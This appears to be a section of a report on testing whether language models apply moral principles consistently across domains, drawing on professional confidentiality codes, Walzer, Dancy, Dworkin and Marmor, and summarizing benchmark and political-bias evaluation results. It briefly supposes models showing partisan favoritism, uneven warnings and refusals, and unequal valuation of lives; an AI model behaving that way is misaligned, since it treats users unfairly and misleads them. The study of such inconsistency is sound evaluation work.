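A rule that justifies treating two domains differently can't mention the domains, because "doctors keep secrets and banks don't" only restates the two verdicts. Testing the rule on a third domain helps expose a rule invented to excuse one difference, because such a rule will often conflict with the model's verdicts elsewhere.

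### A doctor, a bank and a lawyer

A patient mentions to his doctor that he hides part of his income from the tax office. A bank sees deposits that suggest a customer is doing the same. Suppose a model advises the doctor to keep quiet and the bank to report the customer.

The model can't defend this by arguing that medical secrets are more personal than financial ones, because the doctor and the bank hold the same secret. A better defense would be based on what people do when they expect to be reported. In discussing guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, Keegan and Levenson point out that without confidentiality patients might not seek care when they need it. Tax evaders might avoid banks for the same reason, but that would make their money harder to hide, which is part of the purpose of reporting.

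The general rule is that professionals should keep a secret if fear of disclosure would stop people from getting help they badly need, unless disclosure would prevent serious harm. Suppose the man tells his defense lawyer about the hidden income. People might go without a proper defense if they expected their lawyers to report them, so the rule requires silence. If the model tells the lawyer to report him, it isn't following this rule and has to name another difference.

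Even if the model passes, it may be following a different rule. The bank's accounts hold the hidden money, while the doctor and the defense lawyer play no part in the evasion, so the model might be applying the rule that professionals should report wrongdoing only when it uses their own services. Both rules fit all three cases. But if the client asks the lawyer to draw up papers that will hide next year's income, the first rule still favors silence and the second favors reporting.

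Real codes for lawyers contain elements of both rules. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) compares the codes of several professions and finds that lawyers' duty of secrecy is worded the most absolutely. But lawyers may disclose information to prevent a continuing or future crime or fraud that uses their services.

Sometimes a single rule leads to different behavior in different domains without making an exception for any of them. According to MDU's *Disclosure without consent*, guidance from a British organization that advises doctors, a doctor should ordinarily ask for the patient's views before disclosing a secret in the public interest. GMC's *Disclosing patients' personal information* lets doctors skip asking for consent if asking would defeat the purpose of disclosure, for example by hampering the detection of a serious crime. A bank that warned a customer before reporting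 him would give him time to move the money. A model that tells doctors to ask first and banks to report without warning the customer could therefore be applying the same rule to both.

A bad rule can also pass the test. A model that protected rich clients' secrets but reported poor clients would be consistent across all three professions. The investigator also has to judge whether the difference is relevant to why secrecy matters.

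### Walzer: different goods, different principles

Anyone who uses this test assumes that one principle covers every domain until something justifies an exception. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer rejected that assumption for the distribution of goods in *Spheres of Justice* (1983). He argued that the right way to distribute a good depends on its social meaning, roughly what the members of a society understand it to be for. According to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's review in The New York Review of Books, Walzer thought this meant that his own society should distribute medical care by need, punishment by desert, higher education by talent, and wealth by skill and luck in the market.

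On this view, if a model gives flood relief to the neediest households and university places to the best students, the difference needs no explanation. Relief and education are different goods, so there is no reason to expect one rule of fairness for both.

Walzer could still call some differences arbitrary, because a society may distribute a good in a way that contradicts that good's meaning. This often happens because people who hold one good use it to take control of another. In a July 1983 letter to The New York Review of Books, he cited wealthy people buying public offices and punishment falling on the poor instead of the guilty. Knoll (2019), in *Michael Walzer's Republican Theory of Distributive Justice*, reads the theory as a defense of equal freedom from this kind of domination.

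An investigator could apply the idea by comparing cases that involve the same good, such as medical care. If a model gives kidneys to the sickest patients but lets a hospital's biggest donor jump the queue for a hip replacement, it has allocated care in the second case by money rather than medical need.

Dworkin objected that people disagree about what goods mean. The United States pays for some medical care for the old and the poor, while the rich buy better care for themselves. One could conclude that Americans believe medical care should go to those who need it but sometimes fail to live up to that, that they believe it should be sold on the market with a few exceptions, or that they have deliberately chosen a compromise. Dworkin also objected that, on Walzer's account, a caste system is just in any society whose traditions accept it, whereas he thought justice should give us a standard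 for criticizing those traditions.

Walzer replied that a careful interpreter can tell a deep account of a society's history and institutions from a shallow one, much as a judge finds the principles behind a body of law. Dworkin answered that when two interpretations fit much of the record, the judge has to pick the one closer to justice, so justice can't come from the record alone. Mullenix (1984), in *The Limits of Complex Equality*, also found no clear method in Walzer's theory for resolving such conflicts.

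Dworkin has the stronger argument here, at least for testing a model. Social meanings are often unsettled on contested policy questions, so Walzer's approach gives firm answers mainly where almost everyone agrees, such as on whether criminal verdicts may be sold. A model also serves many societies, and the investigator would have to decide whose understanding of medicine it should follow. Because Walzer's theory concerns who should get which goods, it offers little help in deciding whether the law may forbid a risky choice.

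### Dancy: reasons that change sides

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy doubts that moral judgment needs principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that a consideration can count for an act in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. He thinks reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. Similarly, the fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it in protest if the law should not regulate that part of life.

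Dancy still accepts that if a consideration counts in favor of an action in one case and against it in another, something must explain the change, such as a condition that only the first case met. For example, a promise normally gives you a reason to do what you promised, but it may not if someone forced you to make it. The absence of force is an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count as a reason but isn't a further reason to keep it. Similarly, a borrower's consent might count in favor of allowing a loan only if the borrower had some alternative.

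Dancy's objection to the three-step test concerns the third domain. He thinks it is sensible to check whether a feature that mattered in one case also matters in another, but a mistake to infer that it must. If fear of disclosure explains a model's advice to the doctor but not its advice to the lawyer, a particularist would look for something else in the lawyer's case that might explain the advice before calling the model inconsistent.

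This seems to let anyone escape a plain duty by finding some difference in their own case, a problem Dancy discusses as special pleading. He answers that people should look again, as hard as they can, at the reasons in the case. That is good advice for a conscientious person, but an investigator can't know how carefully a model has examined those reasons.

An investigator can test a model's explanation by changing the case. Suppose a model recommends banning a loan because the borrower has no other way to pay the rent. The investigator can give the borrower ample savings and ask again. If the model still recommends the ban, the borrower's lack of alternatives can't be the whole explanation. A particularist can accept this test because it doesn't require the same fact to matter in any other case.

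Particularists also expect good judges to be predictable. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* (2004) quotes his view that we can rely on people to do what is right without needing principles to predict what they will do. On this account, a particularist is predictable because she assesses reasons reliably. Erratic verdicts therefore count against a model whether or not morality has principles.

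Generalists, who oppose Dancy's view, have a strong reply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's argument that reasons can vary from case to case and still follow rules, as long as the rules include the conditions under which each reason counts. The liberty rule already includes such conditions, since a person's choice settles the matter only if that person is competent and informed. The entry also describes Selim Berker's objection that if no finite formula can describe how reasons combine into a verdict, it is unclear what it means for any one of them to "count in favor" of an act.

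### ContextAdapt: three values in four professions

Walzer and Dancy both leave an investigator to judge which differences matter. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi avoided much of that judgment by using professional codes as the reference. Their September 2026 study covers honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. They used 24 codes and similar documents to work out what each value normally requires in each profession, whom it protects, and when exceptions apply.

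They then wrote 107 scenarios, of which 80 test the normal rules, 24 test exceptions, and three concern norms too contested to score. Where possible, they adapted the same template to several professions. In one template, someone asks a direct question whose honest answer is unwelcome. A patient asks whether an operation will affect a physically demanding job, a client asks about the chances of winning at trial, a saver asks about retiring at 60, and an informant asks whether an intelligence officer could really help if things went wrong.

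The exception scenarios test whether a model recognizes when an exception no longer applies. For example, a solicitor may file papers without instructions if the client is unconscious in the hospital, the deadline is today and the right step is uncontroversial. The solicitor may not do so if the client has only missed two calls and there is no urgent deadline.

Twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered each scenario ten times. Three AI judges compared the recommended actions with the codes and gave half credit for partial matches. Scores averaged 95.9 percent, ranging from 90.6 percent for confidentiality in medicine to 99.4 percent for honesty in finance. The models more often missed an exception that applied (3.5 percent of the relevant responses) than invoked one that didn't (1.3 percent).

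Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi acknowledge that these scores don't establish that the models understand the differences between professions. In the template about unwelcome answers, the reference answer is to be candid in all four professions, so a model that always gave the candid answer would get all four right even if it had learned nothing about professional codes.

The models' justifications varied much more. On average, 46.1 percent of the justifications the judges could classify used the correct professional framework, 42.1 percent appealed to a general value such as honesty, and 10.7 percent relied on ordinary moral intuition. The share using the correct framework ranged from 25.6 percent for Gemma 2 27B to 76.9 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

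A low share doesn't necessarily mean that a model lacks knowledge of the code. The prompt instructed models to consider any facts and obligations they judged relevant, but didn't require them to cite professional rules. The exact percentages also depend on the judge. Command A found the correct framework in 28.9 percent of responses, and the other two judges in about half. But all three ranked the same models first and last, so the large differences between models are probably real.

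### When only the stakes change

In a second experiment, with 144 scenarios, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi varied details that shouldn't change the right answer under the codes. Naming the profession, or making the model an adviser instead of the decision-maker, changed the average score by about one point. Raising the stakes increased it from 83.4 to 93.7 percent.

That average combines large changes in opposite directions. In the medical honesty scenarios, where the correct action was to tell the patient something, Llama 3.1 70B rose from 8.8 percent at low stakes to 100 percent at high stakes. In the medical confidentiality scenarios, where the correct action was to keep a secret, Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5 percent at low stakes to 30 percent at high stakes, and 10 of the 12 models did worse when the stakes were high.

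Two models show both patterns clearly:

| Model | Honesty, low stakes | Honesty, high stakes | Confidentiality, low stakes | Confidentiality, high stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 17.9% | 97.4% | 96.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 35.0% | 100% | 100% | 73.8% |

A single rule, "disclose information when a lot depends on it," would explain the direction of all these changes. The models may therefore be following this rule fairly consistently across honesty and confidentiality, even though it differs from the codes.

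Whether this is a fault depends on where the codes set their thresholds. The MDU advises that disclosure may be justified if silence could expose others to a risk of death or serious harm, so severity is part of the rule. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tried to keep the low-stakes and high-stakes versions on the same side of that threshold, but no doctor or other professional checked their scenarios. If a high-stakes version did cross it, a model was right to change its answer. Similarly, a doctor might reasonably leave out a trivial detail. Expert review of the few scenarios with the largest changes would help settle whether those changes were justified.

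The size of a gap can also depend on the judge. For secrecy that intelligence officers owe to institutions, the combined judgments showed a 78.3-point gap between high and low stakes, but GPT-5.6 Luna's judgments showed almost none. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi treat that result only as an illustration.

### Why a code can settle what a policy debate cannot

A professional code can supply a reference answer because a recognized body has written down what members of the profession should do. For example, whether a solicitor may act without instructions depends partly on the existing rules of the job. But no professional body has the authority to settle what the law ought to be, such as whether it should cap interest rates, and people who agree on every fact about lending can still disagree about that.

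The same subject can raise questions about what the rules require and about what they should require. An investigator can check a model's advice to a bank employee about a suspicious deposit against the current reporting rules. But if the question is whether governments should require such reports, citing the rules would assume the answer. On questions like that, the investigator can show that a model's stated reason fails to explain its verdicts, but can't look up whether the verdicts are right.

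Codes also have gaps and conflicts. The GMC's *Confidentiality* notes that "serious crime" has no agreed definition, although British doctors may have to decide whether a crime is serious enough to justify disclosure. Under the American Nurses Association's code, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi summarize it, protecting a patient's secret can be ethical even when the state requires a report. Their documents come mostly from British, American and international bodies, so a model could depart from them by following another country's code.

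Professions may also write rules that suit themselves. Lawyers' associations wrote much of the guidance that gives lawyers strong secrecy. The need for a fair defense may justify this secrecy, but Coase suspected that intellectuals favor freedom in their own market, and the same suspicion could apply to lawyers. A model whose answers match professional codes may have learned arbitrary distinctions along with good ones.

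### Task, model and language in real conversations

In *Values in the Wild*, Anthropic researchers Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude to label the values it had expressed in 308,210 real conversations that called for subjective judgment, and found 3,307 distinct values. Claude expressed "healthy boundaries" especially often when giving relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when discussing controversial events, and "human agency" when discussing technology ethics.

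None of this is inconsistent, because different questions raise different considerations. Values that appear under several names are harder to judge. Huang and colleagues found autonomy as "patient autonomy" in healthcare, "team autonomy" at work and "learner autonomy" in education. These could be applications of one principle, but the labels don't show how much weight Claude gave it. Claude could mention autonomy in two conversations, yet support a patient who refuses surgery and overrule a student who refuses homework. The student's age might justify that difference, and the investigator could test this by asking about an adult student.

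Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) compares 309,815 subjective conversations across three Claude models and 20 languages. It scores each conversation on four axes, including deference versus caution and warmth versus rigor, and controls for the task, the topic and the values users expressed. Sonnet 4.6 leaned towards deference by 0.14 standard deviations, and Opus 4.7 towards caution by 0.24. These differences are small; if the scores were normally distributed, a random Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 one only about 61 percent of the time. The four axes captured just 15 percent of the variation in values, so the models could differ in many ways that this comparison misses.

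Claude's warmth and rigor varied most across languages. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and the most rigor in English and Russian. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. Anthropic doesn't know how much of this variation is desirable, since languages have different conversational norms.

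The three-step test can help here. The difference might be that speakers of some languages expect gentler criticism, and the rule would be to adapt the tone but keep the assessment the same. An investigator could ask Claude in both languages how likely the plan is to fail, specifying the same city and customers. If the odds are better in Hindi, politeness doesn't justify the gap. If they match, the investigator can try another domain and ask about a patient's chances of surviving an operation. The wording may again be gentler in Hindi, but the odds should be the same.

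## Deciding whether coherent values are desirable

If Claude gave the same business plan better odds in Hindi than in Russian, hardly anyone would defend the difference. People disagree much more about whether a model should have coherent views on drugs, loans and flood relief, and some researchers think a system with users all over the world should not have a single set of values.

A model's conduct towards users is distinct from its views on policy. Its conduct includes what it explains, which risks it warns about and which requests it refuses, while its views on policy are its answers to questions about what the law should be. A model might warn one user about the dangers of online betting, then help another buy shares with borrowed money without any warning, although both could lose their savings. Its conduct would be inconsistent even if it never gave an opinion on how the law should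 treat either activity.

Coherence also requires more than consistency. The legal philosopher Andrei Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, gives the example of three statements: John is a law professor, 2 + 2 = 4, and all swans are white. They don't contradict each other, but they aren't coherent, because nothing connects them. Coherent values have to support each other somehow, though Marmor admits he can't say precisely what this means. A model could apply the liberty rule consistently to drugs and loans while its views on fairness had nothing to do with that rule. So an argument against coherent values isn't necessarily an argument against applying one principle consistently.

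### Trust

Ajayi and colleagues argue that people can trust an autonomous agent only if its values are coherent and reasonable, meaning that a pluralistic society can accept them. Allowing the drug and banning the loan are both reasonable in this sense. But if a model's values aren't coherent, someone who knows only that it would allow the drug can't predict what it will do about the loan.

The argument assumes that people can rely on an agent in a new situation only if they can predict roughly what it will do. But people often limit what strangers can do so that they can rely on them without being able to predict them. A bank can let a new clerk approve loans of up to $1,000 and have a manager check anything larger. That works only if someone has time to check, and nobody checks most of what a chatbot tells its users.

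The argument also assumes that an agent is predictable only if its values are coherent, but any regular pattern would make it predictable. After enough questions, a user could remember that a model allows drugs and bans costly loans. Those answers wouldn't help the user predict its position on something new, such as a brain implant that improves memory and sometimes causes seizures, but someone who knows that the model follows the liberty rule could make a good guess. Ajayi and colleagues think for a similar reason that coherence is probably necessary for agents that people can trust in situations unlike those in their training.

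This is a good reason to want coherence, but only if users know the model's values. A model could have many perfectly coherent values and still be unpredictable to anyone who didn't know how it weighed them.

### Dworkin's argument from integrity

Ronald Dworkin argued in *Law's Empire* (1986) that lawmakers should try to make the whole body of law morally coherent, and that judges should interpret it as coherent where they can. He called this integrity. The table sets out his reasoning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretation and Coherence in Legal Reasoning* describes it, with a reply to each step.

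| Step | Reply |
|---|---|
| The state forces people to obey the law, so the law has to justify that force. | A chatbot's opinion about rent control forces nobody to do anything. |
| The best justification is that citizens form a community of principle, in which common principles govern everyone's rights and responsibilities. | Marmor, following the philosopher John Rawls, denies that a liberal democracy is a community of this kind, because its citizens reasonably hold conflicting moral doctrines. |
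| The law can express the principles of such a community only if it speaks with one voice. | For the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, the law claims authority because its directives are supposed to help people do what they already have reason to do. Directives could do that without expressing one moral outlook. |

Dworkin's best-known example is a "checkerboard" law that allows abortion for women born on even days of the month and forbids it for women born on odd days. The law gives each side part of what it wants, yet almost everyone would reject it. Dworkin argues that this is because no single moral outlook could justify both halves. Marmor thinks there is a simpler explanation, which is that there is no good reason to treat the two groups of women differently. Some arbitrary lines are fine, such as the birth date that decides who can vote in the next election, because there is a good reason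 to draw a line somewhere.

Marmor's explanation is enough to judge a model. If a model's answers would allow the drug but ban the loan, an investigator can ask what reason supports the difference without asking whether all the model's values fit together.

Raz objected more generally to the importance that legal philosophers give to coherence. In *The Relevance of Coherence*, Raz (1992) suspected that coherence theories of law and morality owed much of their popularity to Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that coherence is sometimes desirable in court decisions, but asked why a judge should ever give up the morally best decision for coherence.

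He offered one limited answer, which supports coherence within a branch of law but not across all of it. A court can decide only the case before it, so a ruling that departs from settled law may leave conflicting rules in force, whereas a legislature can reform a whole area at once. *A Revision of the Constitutive and Epistemic Coherence Theories in Law* (2001) argues that Raz described one kind of coherence theory too narrowly and that his criticism of another rests on a conceptual mistake. Even if that is right, a supporter of coherence still has to answer Raz's question about the judge.

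If the drug and the loan don't differ in any relevant way, a model that treats them differently has made at least one mistake. The inconsistency doesn't show which verdict is wrong, so a developer could make the model consistent by changing the verdict that was right.

### Principles that appear only when convenient

Checking for consistency can also expose favoritism. If a model drops its stated reason for a verdict when that reason would help the other side, something else probably decided the verdict. For example, a model might refuse to write a joke about a senator, saying it doesn't mock real people, then write one about a senator from the other party.

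A model may apply a principle to one subject and not another without favoring a party. If it has learned Converse's packages of opinions from its training text, it might drop the principle because people who write about the second subject rarely mention it. The user who gets the worse treatment can complain whether or not the model favors a party, but an investigator needs evidence from many cases before calling it favoritism.

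Consistency can't rule out favoritism either, because someone can choose a principle for its results. The owner of a lending company might sincerely apply "adults may take financial risks" to every customer and competitor. *Governing AI through character* raises a similar concern about AI companies. It uses "moral compression" to mean turning many moral languages and disagreements into a portable principle, label, score or ranked list. A company's own judgments often enter at this stage, when it chooses principles, prompts and thresholds. Applying the resulting principle consistently doesn't remove those judgments, but if the company publishes the principle, outsiders can at least read it and object.

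### Coherent mistakes

A coherent set of values can still be a bad one. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o values American and Japanese lives unequally. A perfectly coherent model with the same exchange rate between lives would apply it to vaccines, flood relief and asylum claims, while a less coherent model might show it only when asked to compare deaths in the two countries.

This objection shows that coherence isn't sufficient for good values. Ajayi and colleagues don't claim that it is, since they also require values to be reasonable. The harder question is whether coherence makes bad values more dangerous.

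Suppose a government uses one model in five departments, and the model undervalues foreigners' lives. If the model is coherent, it makes this mistake in all five departments, and a competent audit of any one of them will find it. If it makes the mistake in only one department, it does about a fifth of the harm, but an audit of one department chosen at random will miss the problem four times out of five. Coherence is therefore an advantage if someone audits the model before using it and fixes what the audit finds, but without an audit the coherent model does more harm.

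### Values that conflict

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that there are many genuine values, that they conflict, and that no common measure can settle every conflict. Liberty and equality are the usual example. Marmor, who credits Berlin with the most famous statement of this view, adds that almost any full account of morality will be somewhat incoherent because morality answers to many different human concerns. On this view, forcing those concerns into one scheme means leaving some out. Lehrer (2025) applies a similar idea to AI in *AI Safety Requires Pluralism, Not a Single Moral Operating System*, arguing that ethical intelligence requires competing virtues to coexist.

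Berlin's view that values conflict is compatible with consistency. Marmor points out that protecting the environment can put poor people out of work, and that a rational person can care about both the environment and those jobs. That person can also treat similar conflicts alike. If a hundred jobs justify draining a wetland in one town, they should justify draining a similar wetland in the next. Berlin's view is a strong argument against expecting a model to rank everything it values in a single order, but a much weaker argument against expecting it to apply a principle the same way to matched cases.

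The claim that no common measure exists is more troublesome. Suppose that in the drug and loan cases, freedom and safety are neither equally important nor one more important than the other. A model could then recommend allowing the drug and banning the loan without being wrong about either value. But the borrower could still ask why drug users may choose their own risks when borrowers may not, and "either answer was acceptable" would be a poor reply.

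The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people with different theories can settle cases through what he called incompletely theorized agreements. They agree on a result, and perhaps on a narrow reason for it, without agreeing on anything deeper. For example, one member of a hospital committee might believe that patients have a right to refuse surgery, while another believes only that requiring consent leads to better results. Both can support a rule that surgeons need consent, but they might never write it if the chair insisted on settling the theory first.

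Agreements like this can break down in unfamiliar cases. If a patient refuses treatment for a dangerous infectious disease, the committee member who cares only about results may want to override the refusal, while the other may not. Language models get unfamiliar questions all the time, so Sunstein's idea is more useful as a way for people to agree on a model specification than as a description of how the model should decide. They can agree, for their own reasons, that the model should tell patients the real odds, and then expect it to do so in every specialty.

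Marmor also argues that incoherence in law often comes from good institutions. Different agencies pursue different goals, parties have to bargain, and a new government leaves many of its predecessor's laws in place partly out of respect for the people who supported them. Fully coherent law would require one side to impose its whole moral outlook on everyone else.

This is a good defense of inconsistent law, but it doesn't apply well to models. When a country treats drugs and loans differently, the difference may come from a bargain that voters can reopen. A model may have picked up the same difference from its training examples without anyone bargaining over it, and voters have no direct way to change it.

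### One model for people who disagree

In *Nature*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers identify moral pluralism as a special challenge for AI systems used around the world. As Wasson and colleagues summarize their view, a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments in parallel instead of one consistent set. The argument is that reasonable people and cultures have different moralities, so a single set of commitments would favor some users' morality over others'.

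A model can work from several sets of commitments and apply each consistently. One user may believe that adults can run their own risks, and another that the law should shield people from ruin. If both ask what their principle implies, the model should tell the first user that it allows both risky drugs and risky loans, and the second that it forbids both. The model would be inconsistent if it applied the first user's principle correctly to drugs but abandoned it for loans.

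Haas and colleagues don't defend every kind of variation either. They want tests of whether models can tell relevant considerations from irrelevant ones, according to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one co-author teaches. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week is irrelevant, so a model whose judgment of a lie changed with the day would fail such a test, even if it could represent many moralities.

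It is also unclear how a model should choose among its sets of commitments. Wasson and colleagues propose their mixture of rankings to measure this kind of pluralism. But if a model drew a ranking at random for each answer, it would represent many moralities overall, while each user would get an answer that fit their own morality only by luck. Guessing the user's morality and agreeing with it would be no better, because it would flatter users instead of informing them. A model could avoid both problems by saying which principle it is applying and letting the user choose another.

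Wasson and colleagues suggest that high-stakes work governed by a protocol may call for a single ordering of values. For example, if two people call an ambulance with the same symptoms, the dispatch software shouldn't give one priority over the other just because it applied different values to each call.

### Neutrality still requires choices

Developers often try to avoid these disputes by having a model decline to take sides. If it never says what the law should be, nobody can complain that its stated views on drugs and loans conflict. Marmor points out that the law can't abstain from judgment, since even a decision not to intervene in a dispute is a judgment. Similarly, a model that declines to take sides still has to decide what to explain, when to warn people and which questions count as contested.

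Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that Claude should try to present multiple perspectives where people lack empirical or moral consensus. This rule is general, so an investigator can test it across domains. Suppose surveys show that the public and relevant experts are equally divided on rent control and on assisted dying. If a model presents both sides on rent control but gives a firm verdict on assisted dying, it isn't applying the rule consistently, even if the verdict is good.

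Anthropic's own test instead measures whether a model treats opposing political sides evenly on the same topic. It gives the model paired requests, such as one about Democratic healthcare policies and one about Republican ones. Another model checks whether both responses have similar depth, engagement and evidence, whether they acknowledge opposing views, and whether the tested model refused. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, even-handedness scores ranged from 66 percent for Llama 4 Maverick to 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent.

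OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The five range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A model grades each response for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
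- covering only one side when the user didn't ask for that
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

OpenAI found about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models than in its earlier ones. Strongly charged liberal questions affected its models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

Both tests are useful, because a model treats users unfairly if it writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other. But a test of principle has to compare different topics, and these tests compare only political slants on one topic. In an invented example of why this matters, someone asks a model for four persuasive essays, and an investigator counts the warnings it adds to each.

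| Subject | Essay for allowing it | Essay for banning it |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | 0 warnings | 0 warnings |
| The loan | 6 warnings | 6 warnings |

The model adds far more warnings when the subject is money. A test across domains shows this because it compares the rows, whereas a test of even-handedness compares only the two essays within each row and finds nothing wrong. A relevant difference between the subjects may justify the extra warnings, but someone who ran only the even-handedness test would have no reason to look for one.

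A model can also fail a test of even-handedness because it is consistent. If it followed the liberty rule in every domain, it might argue better for allowing the drug and the loan than for banning them, and both pairs of arguments would then count as uneven. In OpenAI's test, the same model would lose points for presenting the rule's conclusions as its own political opinions.

Averages can also hide differences between domains. Anthropic's test has an average of nine pairs per topic and weights every pair equally. If each pair were scored as pass or fail, a model could fail every pair on seven topics, perhaps all about housing and debt, pass all the others and still score 95 percent (1,287 out of 1,350).

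The graders make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that in a check on 250 prompts, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. A model could give such responses on some subjects and real help on others.

Later results show that a model can be even-handed without having uniform political positions. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent on the company's evaluation of political bias. Yet when the same model played a voter in the audit based on a survey of American voters, it took left-wing positions on healthcare and right-wing positions on guns.

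### Which kind of coherence each argument supports

The arguments have different force for a model's conduct and for its views on policy.

| Argument | Conduct towards users | Views on policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust requires predictability | Strong, because users act on explanations and warnings | Weak for an opinion in a chat, strong if the model acts on its views |
| Public power should follow one set of principles | Applies when a public body uses the model to deal with citizens | Applies when the model helps to make or enforce rules |
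| Selective principles can hide partiality | Applies to the reasons a model gives for refusals and warnings | Applies to the reasons it gives for verdicts |
| Coherent values can be wrong | A bad rule about warnings or refusals affects users in every domain | A bad trade-off affects every policy the model advises on |
| Values conflict without a common measure | Weak, since most users want accurate information whatever they value | Strong, because many policy questions turn on such conflicts |
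| Users have different moralities | Justifies differences in tone and examples, but not in facts | Strong, because one set of verdicts would favor some users |

The case for consistent conduct is much stronger than the case for coherent views on policy. Someone who supports a cap on interest rates and someone who opposes it both need to know what a loan will cost, and both can reasonably expect a model to be as candid about loan costs as about the side effects of a drug. They have much less reason to agree on which policies the model should favor, or to want it to favor any.

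Some of a model's conduct does involve contested values. A model has to decide how dangerous a request must be before it refuses, and people disagree about how much risk others should be allowed to take. A developer can't satisfy everyone, but it can set one threshold for similar risks, publish it, and apply it to fasting, betting and home wiring alike. Users who think the threshold is too strict would then know what they are objecting to.

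The distinction also becomes less clear when a model acts for an institution. Suppose a city's housing office lets a model rank applicants for apartments. If the model puts the neediest families first in one district and the longest-waiting families first in another, the principle it applies in each district determines who gets a home. Dworkin's argument applies because the city is using public power over people who can't choose another housing office. Marmor's simpler requirement also applies, so the city would have to give a good reason for treating the districts differently. Neither argument settles whether need or waiting time should come first. The city council has to decide that, and the model should then apply the council's rule in both districts.

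## How training creates inconsistency and how it can reduce it

Suppose an audit finds that a model supports free choice about drugs but not about loans, and nobody can name a relevant difference between the two. The inconsistency could have come from the text the model learned to predict, from post-training, or from a specification that left the question open. Researchers have looked for political patterns at each of these stages and have tried several ways of making models more consistent. Most of these methods aim to make models treat left and right alike, so it isn't clear that they would also make a model consistent across drugs and loans.

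### What the training text contains

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open models whose training data don't overlap. They sampled documents at random and used language models to label each one as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the documents from the initial training stage took a political side. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection from this stage, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The two post-training collections contained less political text, but it leaned further left, at 6.3 and 4.5 to one.

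The researchers then scored each collection on the eight policies from the earlier study of European voting-advice statements. A collection's score is the number of documents that support a policy minus the number that oppose it, divided by the total of both. If 600 documents support a bigger welfare state and 400 oppose it, the score is 0.2. The models' answers across the eight policies correlated with these scores at 0.88 on average. Overall, the models supported a liberal society and opposed a liberal economic policy, roughly the pattern of allowing the drug and banning the loan. Law and order had the weakest signal in most collections and most models.

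A model could learn this pattern from writers who are each consistent. Left-leaning documents more often discussed minority rights and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often discussed taxation, gun laws and Christianity. If a model learns the prevailing opinion on each subject, its positions on rents and guns may come from different groups, and nobody in either group needs to have applied the same rule to both. The study didn't test this explanation.

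The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look. Each one uses only eight policies, and for Falcon 2 the 95 percent interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The four collections from the initial stage had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's answers would probably match a collection it had never seen almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say they haven't shown causation. Showing it would require retraining a model without, for example, half of the documents that support rent control, then checking whether only its views on rents changed.

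### What post-training adds

A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet gone through post-training. In the training-data study, the base version of OLMo 3 already leaned the same way as its later versions, only less strongly. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* gives post-training a much bigger role. It tested the base and finished versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the American survey questions, and placed each version on a scale where the average strong Democrat scored -3.06 in 2022 and the average strong Republican about +4.2.

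Two of the three base models scored close to the center, and Llama scored -1.73. After post-training, all three scored about -2.75. The base models also gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, at least as mixed as the median voter's, while the post-trained models were about as one-sided as strong partisans.

Some of this change may only mean that the finished models understood the task better. The base models gave the same answer more than 85 percent of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the options. Because guesses match half the time by luck, the base models could still have been guessing on up to 30 percent of questions. If a finished model that gives 82 percent of its answers on one side started guessing on 30 percent of the questions, its variance would rise from 0.60 to about 0.80, which is the median voter's level. Guessing could therefore explain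 a base model whose variance matched the median voter's, but not one whose answers were split almost evenly between the two sides.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang seem to have found the opposite, since their base models were more consistent than their tuned ones. But they measured whether a model's answers stayed the same across paraphrases and related questions on one topic. A base model that supported rent control and opposed a minimum wage, however the questions were worded, would do very well on their test but look politically mixed on the American survey. Both results can be right, because post-training could make a model's answers less stable on contested topics and more partisan overall.

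Neither result shows that post-training makes a model more principled. Making a model's answers follow party lines makes it more like Model A from the worked example, which was perfectly consistent on the left-right key and as inconsistent as possible on the liberty key.

### Training on one topic can move the others

Several experiments suggest that post-training doesn't teach each position separately, which makes it hard for a developer to correct the loan answer without changing other answers too.

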